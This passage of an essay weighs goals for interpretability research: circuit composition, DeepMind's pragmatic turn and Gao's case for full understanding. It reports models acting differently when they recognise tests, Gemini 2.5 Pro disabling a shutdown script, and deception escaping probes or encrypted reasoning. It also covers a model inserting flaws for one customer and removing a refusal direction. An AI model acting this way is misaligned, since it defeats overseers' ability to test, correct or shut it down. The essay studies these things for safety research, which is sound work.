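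So a researcher who had explained every simple circuit would still not have explained how the model combines them. The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because performance on a harder task may drop more whichever nodes are removed. When Sheng and Fu compared smaller sets of bridge nodes with similar nodes from elsewhere in the circuit, the difference varied by task.

*Circuit Compositions* (2024) joins circuits directly, by taking the union of pairs of circuits for operations on strings of symbols, such as swapping or reversing them. Some unions could do tasks that neither circuit could do alone. On tasks that one of the two circuits could already do, the union's accuracy was generally a blend of theirs, so it often did worse than the better circuit. A researcher who could explain each circuit perfectly would therefore still have to test the pair together.

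The most encouraging result comes from *CircuitTree* (2026), which joins many circuits, rather than a pair, into a system that transcribes syllables. The joined system reached 64.8% accuracy, compared with 66.0% when the circuits ran separately, so joining them lost very little. However, these circuits were meant to be combined, unlike those in an ordinary model. The best check for an ordinary model's circuits is the one proposed for parameter decomposition, which keeps everything needed for several prompts and tests whether the model still handles each of them.

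### A rule for each use

How much a judge should worry about all this depends on what she wants the explanation for.

An engineer debugging one behaviour needs rigour on that behaviour and coverage only of its close variants. For example, Chinchilla has trouble with multiple-choice questions when the answers are labelled with numbers instead of letters. Lieberum and colleagues looked into this briefly and found that the information at the numbers seemed intact, but the relevant attention heads barely attended to it. To fix this, the engineer would start with the heads' queries and keys. She should trace the circuit on both numbered and lettered questions, since an account based only on letters would miss the fault. After the repair, she should test new questions with numbers, letters and other labels, and then some unrelated tasks, because the heads she changed may serve those too. If the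 repair passes these tests, she has enough coverage for her purpose, even though she has explained less than 1% of the model.

Coverage comes first when the goal is to rule out a hidden mechanism. Suppose an auditor wants to show that a coding model does not insert security flaws for one particular customer. She needs to understand every part of the model that could be involved, but only well enough to exclude this danger. She also has to check the connections between those parts. The model may have good reasons both to recognise the customer's name and to know what insecure code looks like, and the danger would lie in a connection from one to the other.

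Explaining most of the model may help an auditor less than it seems, because the parts she hasn't checked are probably the ones her method handles badly. A mechanism of a kind it handles badly could sit entirely among them. If she had checked 90% of the parts, her chance of missing every part of a five-part mechanism would be one in 100,000 if those parts were scattered at random, but it could be much higher if they were concentrated in the unchecked 10%. Olah makes a similar point in his talk when he says that unknown behaviours can always appear until researchers understand superposition. At the coverage methods have reached so far, an auditor can report a mechanism she found, or say where she looked without finding one, but she can't certify that a large model has none.

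Researchers need to be rigorous about every case they count, but they can get coverage by sampling. They could draw 50 features at random from a model instead of choosing promising circuits, spend the same time on each, and publish the failures along with the successes. If 10 of the 50 explanations survived severe tests, the 95% confidence interval for the share of features they could explain this way would run from about 10% to 34%. This estimate is rough, but it avoids the bias towards easy cases and takes far less work than explaining the whole model. The researchers could then look for the same 10 circuits in models from other families, to learn which occur in networks generally and which are specific to the first model.

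## Whether complete understanding is the right target

Sampling features at random can show how much of a model researchers are able to explain, but not whether the rest is worth explaining. Olah's fifth and sixth requirements rest on the assumption that it is. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up full reverse-engineering as its goal. A few days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI published a defence of that goal.

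### Starting from a task

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a different way to choose and judge research. Researchers first pick a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested. Nobody can experiment on future models, so they pick a "proxy task", an objective test on a current model that tracks progress towards the goal. They start with the methods that take the least effort, including rewording the prompt and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only when those fail. Researchers may follow their curiosity, ideally for about two weeks, but should then find a task that confirms what they think they have learned.

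The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore made a steering vector by taking two prompts that differed in whether the situation was a test and subtracting the model's activations on one from its activations on the other. Subtracting this vector while the model ran made it less inclined to treat a situation as a test, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

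Lindsey's team did not need to know how the model recognises tests. Sparse autoencoders, the product of years of work by many researchers, did no better than a vector derived from one pair of prompts. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* calls the pursuit of near-complete understanding useless in this case.

Another investigation did not use the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when a message warned that it would shut down before it had finished, and sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. Google DeepMind's researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. This work would completely fail Olah's first requirement, but it answered the question of whether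 the behaviour was sinister. The answer may not apply to other models, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

The team says it changed course for two main reasons. Current models show behaviour worth studying, such as deception and awareness of being tested, that earlier models did not, and full reverse-engineering had produced disappointing results. They suspect that networks contain some legible structure, which accounts for most of a model's behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. In their view, past successes came from studying the legible structure, and researchers have made little progress on the rest. They don't want ambitious work to stop, but would judge it by its results on tasks instead of its approximation error.

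### Where sparse autoencoders lost to simpler methods

The team reached this view partly through its work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It had measured progress by how well a dictionary reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, and the scores improved. A perfect reconstruction would have been a great success, but the researchers did not know what a slightly smaller error would allow anyone to do.

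Proxy tasks gave clearer results. In one, the researchers compared an ordinary linear probe, which can use every activation in a layer, with a sparse autoencoder probe, which can use only a few dictionary entries. The sparse autoencoder probe mostly did not cope better with unfamiliar inputs, though the researchers had predicted that it would. They expected an advantage because an ordinary probe can more easily learn accidental patterns in its training data. For example, if most of the harmful requests in a training set happened to be long, an ordinary probe might partly learn to detect length, while a probe restricted to entries such as "asks how to make a weapon" would have less chance to.

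*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, reports that the autoencoders also did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and that the team announced in March 2025 that it was giving them lower priority. Results were similarly poor for unlearning, or making a model forget particular knowledge. Google DeepMind mentions one partial exception, a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which autoencoders seemed better at detecting personal information, though they did worse on English-only data.

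In all these tasks, researchers could name what they were looking for in advance and collect examples of it, so the negative results don't show that dictionaries fail at discovery. Olah's third requirement concerns things that nobody has thought to look for, and the team still rates the method highly for finding them. Dictionaries helped researchers discover that models represent whether they know facts about a person, and extract a hidden goal from a model. The negative results do weaken the claim that dictionary entries are the variables the network itself uses, because a probe built from the right variables should have worked on new inputs at least as well as an ordinary probe.

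### Gao's defence of the ambitious goal

Gao wrote *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* as a personal opinion, not on behalf of OpenAI's team. He compares understanding a model to using a debugger, a tool for pausing a program and inspecting it. Without one, programmers print a few values, guess what went wrong, and try again. Each attempt yields a little information, which can mislead them. With a debugger, they often notice several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects understanding to matter most when a model's behaviour fits more than one explanation, such as when a well-behaved model may be scheming.

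He also expects future systems to differ greatly from current ones, so he wants knowledge that will carry over. Developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to keep it working, or at least to notice before it fails, than developers who only adjusted settings until the problem went away.

The Sonnet example supports him more than it seems to. Google DeepMind notes that several steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more likely to blackmail anyone. A vector could also contain some concept related to misbehaviour, and so cause the misaligned behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doubts that this happened with Sonnet but says that researchers need to check. So an auditor can't tell from the 8% how the model would behave in real use unless she knows what the vector changed, which is a question about mechanisms.

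Gao answers the complaint about feedback by arguing that researchers can already measure progress towards full understanding. They can test a written explanation of a feature by putting the activations it predicts into the model, and test a circuit with causal scrubbing or a successor to it. He says the strongest metrics researchers can devise give every existing method a score of exactly zero. He takes this as a sign that the field has plenty of room to improve, and he wants researchers to move to stricter metrics as methods get better. But he thinks they have little incentive to use a stricter test, because it makes new results look no more impressive than old ones.

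As evidence of progress, he compares OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers with the 2022 circuit for "Mary" and "John". The attention heads in that circuit have 64 channels each, or over 1,500 in total, while the sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The ablation test for the sparse models was also slightly stricter, because the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over all the training text instead of just the task's sentences. But the sparse models were trained to have small circuits, so part of the improvement comes from changing the network rather than understanding it better.

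Researchers also can't use a metric on which every method scores zero to tell which method is closest to succeeding. For now they have to rely on weaker metrics, and nobody knows how much a better score on those matters, which is the same problem that troubled Google DeepMind. Gao's two tests are harder to pass without understanding the model than a reconstruction-error test is. His case would be stronger if gains on the weaker tests predicted gains on the strict ones, which researchers can check once any method scores above zero.

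### A terabyte and a paragraph

Even if researchers produced a full explanation of a model, people might be unable to use it. AI Frontiers points out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can keep roughly a paragraph in mind, or less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be at least a billion times shorter than the model. AI Frontiers argues that if such compression were possible, developers could probably have built a far smaller and cheaper model instead. It cites a 2018 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that if simple rules could tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem ages ago.

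The modular-addition network fits this argument well. A few lines of trigonometry explain how it works, and anyone who understands them can replace the network with one line of code. A language model is different because it stores far too many facts to fit in a paragraph.

However, an explanation doesn't have to fit in a paragraph to meet the requirements on Olah's list. Programmers can't remember all of an operating system's source code, but they still find faults in it because they can look up the part they need. A short explanation can also describe a mechanism without listing its data. For example, "the model looks up which state the city is in" describes the mechanism in one sentence, however many cities the model stores.

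A long explanation is easier to use if it has some large-scale organisation. The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability articles, reports that researchers found many large-scale patterns in image models, both motifs and properties of the whole network, but that superposition has made similar patterns much harder to find in language models. The hope that a language model's explanation would be well organised therefore rests largely on evidence from image models.

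The commentary's point about edge cases is harder to answer. Much of a model's complexity may exist to handle unusual inputs for which no simple rule gives the right answer. A summary leaves out these cases first, and they are often the dangerous ones. For instance, "the model writes secure code" might accurately summarize a model that inserts a flaw for one customer. AI Frontiers also quotes the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that explaining things leads learners to look for general patterns and can make them overlook exceptions.

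The commentary instead recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather without following individual molecules. It notes that models often behave mostly the same after researchers remove whole layers, which suggests that single parts reveal little. But a pattern found by comparing typical honest answers with typical dishonest ones could miss the one customer just as easily. The objection about edge cases applies to any summary, whether bottom-up or top-down.

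### Ruling out hidden structure

Looking up the relevant part works only if nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. A commenter under *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* objects on this basis, asking what "full understanding" could mean.

Complete understanding might mean that some person can answer any question about the model. The commenter considers this unattainable because models absorb more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Gao could reply that the person needs to answer only one question at a time and can study the relevant details as needed. But to be certain of an answer, the person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model makes it wrong. For example, an auditor might find no path from an applicant's gender to a loan decision, but the model could still infer gender from a combination of first name and job title,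 and use that. To rule out every such possibility, the auditor has to account for the whole model.

Gao could then settle for answers that are much more reliable than those of pragmatic methods, though not certain. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this, but now thinks it is hard in practice because of self-repair and "negative heads", which are attention heads that push against the model's answer. The commenter also doubts that such a modest goal should still be called "ambitious". The commenter still likes most of the research Gao describes and expects much of it to suit very different future systems, so the two disagree more about the goal than about which projects to fund.

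Certainty does require accounting for the whole model, as the objection says, but a part can be accounted for without being understood. In their compact proofs, for example, Gross and colleagues guaranteed 95% accuracy while assuming the worst about whatever the explanation left out. An auditor could similarly show that the unexplained parts are too weak to change a decision, without knowing what they do. However, nobody has produced a comparable guarantee for a large language model.

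Other commenters, in the copy of the discussion on the mirror site GreaterWrong, defend ambitious work by pointing to the limits of pragmatic methods. One argues that many of these methods amount to finding a signal and then optimising against it. If developers train a model until a deception probe stops firing, the model may have stopped deceiving, or its deception may now take a form that the probe doesn't detect. The training rewards both outcomes equally. Using the probe only to choose between finished models still favours undetected deception, but less strongly. The commenter thinks that ambitious methods may be harder to fool and would also let developers fix the cause of the deception. Another adds that, in the worst case, an AI system could encrypt its reasoning, which would leave behavioural tests with nothing to detect.

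These are predictions, and researchers could test the first one on small models by training one model against a probe and another against a check based on a known circuit, then comparing how long each check keeps working. Full understanding would have the advantage because it would cover every place the deception could move to. A partial explanation, like a probe, leaves some of those places unchecked, so the argument gives less support to existing methods.

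A mathematician in the same discussion asks whether researchers could explain a model separately on many small sets of inputs without any single explanation covering them all. The circuits that differ from prompt to prompt suggest this could happen. "Full understanding" would then mean a large collection of local explanations, and an auditor would have to check that together they covered every input that matters, including kinds nobody had thought of.

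### What later lists added and dropped

In December 2025 the interpretability company Martian published criteria for a $1 million prize, asking for methods that are generalisable, useful, complete and able to scale. Martian uses "generalisable" to mean that an explanation should hold beyond the inputs on which researchers found it, since that is the main advantage of an explanation over a prediction. Its criteria of completeness and scaling are close to Olah's fifth and sixth requirements.

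Usefulness is a new criterion. Martian complains that researchers often compare interpretability methods only with one another, so a method can look good because the others are weak. It wants direct comparisons with simple alternatives such as linear probes, better prompts and ordinary fine-tuning, and it counts interpretability as successful only if it provides the tools that work best, "with no exceptions". It also asks for regression tests, which check that fixing one behaviour has not damaged others. The prize focuses on models that write code, because researchers can run the code and inspect each step.

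Martian also identifies a gap in the 2021 list. Most methods examine one pass through a network, which produces one token. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate text and may use many samples or outside tools, so part of the algorithm lies in how these steps combine. A complete explanation of the parameters would describe each step, but an auditor would still need an account of the whole process.

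Open Philanthropy, which published Olah's list, returned to the subject in its *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research. It sets separate conditions for each area instead of one list for all interpretability. Anyone proposing a new way to find features has to say which weakness of sparse dictionaries it addresses. The funder prefers substantially new techniques to small changes that raise an established score, which is in tension with Gao's plan to design good metrics and then improve on them steadily. It also warns that a powerful probe can find a feature the model never learned, so it suggests repeating the experiment with random labels and with a randomised model.

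Open Philanthropy asks applicants who propose work on toy models either to name an unexplained phenomenon in language models or to show that reverse-engineering the toy network will teach something new. It sees value in transparent architectures that perform worse than ordinary ones, but sets a high bar for funding them.

| Criterion in 2021 | Martian | Open Philanthropy in 2025 | Google DeepMind |
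|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms from parameters | Wanted, but the tools must also work best | Depends on the area | Not required |
| Rigour | Explanations should hold on new kinds of input | Controls with random labels and randomised models | Predictions that a task could prove wrong |
| Unexpected algorithms | No separate criterion | Interest in features that dictionaries miss | Valued, but only as one use among several |
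| Standard networks | Code models in real use | Toy models allowed; high bar for new architectures | Frontier models preferred; extra justification for toy models |
| Path to full understanding | Kept as "complete" | No general requirement | Dropped as the main goal |
| Manageable cost | Methods must scale to frontier models | No general requirement | Simplest method first |
| *Not in the list:* usefulness | Required | Suggested as one basis for benchmarks | Central |

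Philosophers of science also list virtues that make one explanation better than another. Thomas Kuhn's list has accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have proposed judging interpretability by virtues of this kind. Accuracy corresponds to rigour in Olah's list and scope to coverage, but Olah's list has no counterpart to simplicity. Simplicity could help in choosing between the many explanations that can fit the same network, though counting parts did not settle which of the XOR explanations was right. Fruitfulness, which means leading to new discoveries, is a kind of usefulness that doesn't depend on outperforming a probe.

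### Whether usefulness can replace the older criteria

Usefulness is easier to measure than understanding. If a probe catches 95 of 100 harmful requests and a detector built from a dictionary catches 85, an engineer should normally use the probe, and she can decide that without settling what a feature is. She can't assume that the interpretable detector will do better on unfamiliar requests, since such detectors mostly did worse in Google DeepMind's tests.

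But the model may never use the pattern the probe detects, so a score of 95 gives her no reason to think she could repair the model by changing that pattern.

A useful result is evidence for an explanation only if a wrong explanation would probably not have led to it. Google DeepMind gives the example of researchers who claimed that a single direction controls whether a language model refuses a request. If so, removing the direction should make the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, and it did. The result is useful to an attacker and also tests the explanation, but it doesn't show how the model computes the direction.

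Other tasks are weaker tests of understanding. Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked researchers who did not know the goal to find it. This is close to what an auditor has to do. But the researchers also had a dataset containing a small share of obviously suspicious documents, and Google DeepMind notes that some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. A team could therefore succeed without learning how the network pursued its goal.

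Hidden-goal tests matter because it is otherwise hard to measure how useful a method is for the problems behind Olah's list. Researchers can score a detector for harmful requests against labelled examples, but they have no examples of a problem that nobody knows about, so they have to plant one. The planted problem may be easier to find than a natural one, as with planted algorithms.

Judging everything by tasks could also discourage research whose value is not yet clear. A commenter under the Google DeepMind post objected that neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance how his theory would change the world. The team accepts that open-ended research has sometimes been highly fruitful. Its members disagree about how much of it there should be, but they think researchers already do more of it than its value justifies because it is enjoyable.

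*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a related criticism. Under the pragmatic approach, work on a model's internals has to compete with methods that take less effort. Researchers will then keep whatever improves the metric, whether or not it teaches them anything about the model. The essay's example is NLA, a recent method in which a language model describes another model's activations. Its developers warn that the descriptions can include things the activations do not contain. An auditor might still get good leads from these descriptions but could not treat them as findings.

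This danger depends on how strictly funders apply the rule. Neither the curve circuit nor the explanation of modular addition beat a simple baseline at a practical task, so Martian's "no exceptions" rule would exclude both if taken literally. But Martian also welcomes mathematical definitions of faithfulness for its prize, and these would not directly improve any tool.

AI Frontiers understates the practical returns when it calls them "roughly nonexistent". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists several improvements that came from studying networks' internals. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for examining image classifiers to find one that beat the best existing results. Later, the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. Most of the examples concern performance rather than safety, and none required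 understanding a whole network, so they support interpretability research in general more than they support Olah's fifth requirement.

Full understanding could also come too late to be useful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes that interpretability will succeed before models become overwhelmingly powerful. According to AI Frontiers, he was optimistic in April 2025 about achieving an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Google DeepMind's team gives special weight to the possibility that human-level AI arrives within two to five years of its December 2025 post, or by the end of 2030. If both estimates are right, developers will have to make most of the important decisions without a full explanation of how their models work.

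If researchers need three years to explain a model that its developer replaces after one, their work is useful only to the extent that it applies to later models. For example, a circuit might recur in the successor, or the method might work faster the second time. A funder considering an ambitious project can ask what results it would leave if it stopped after two years, and whether anyone has tested those results on a second model.
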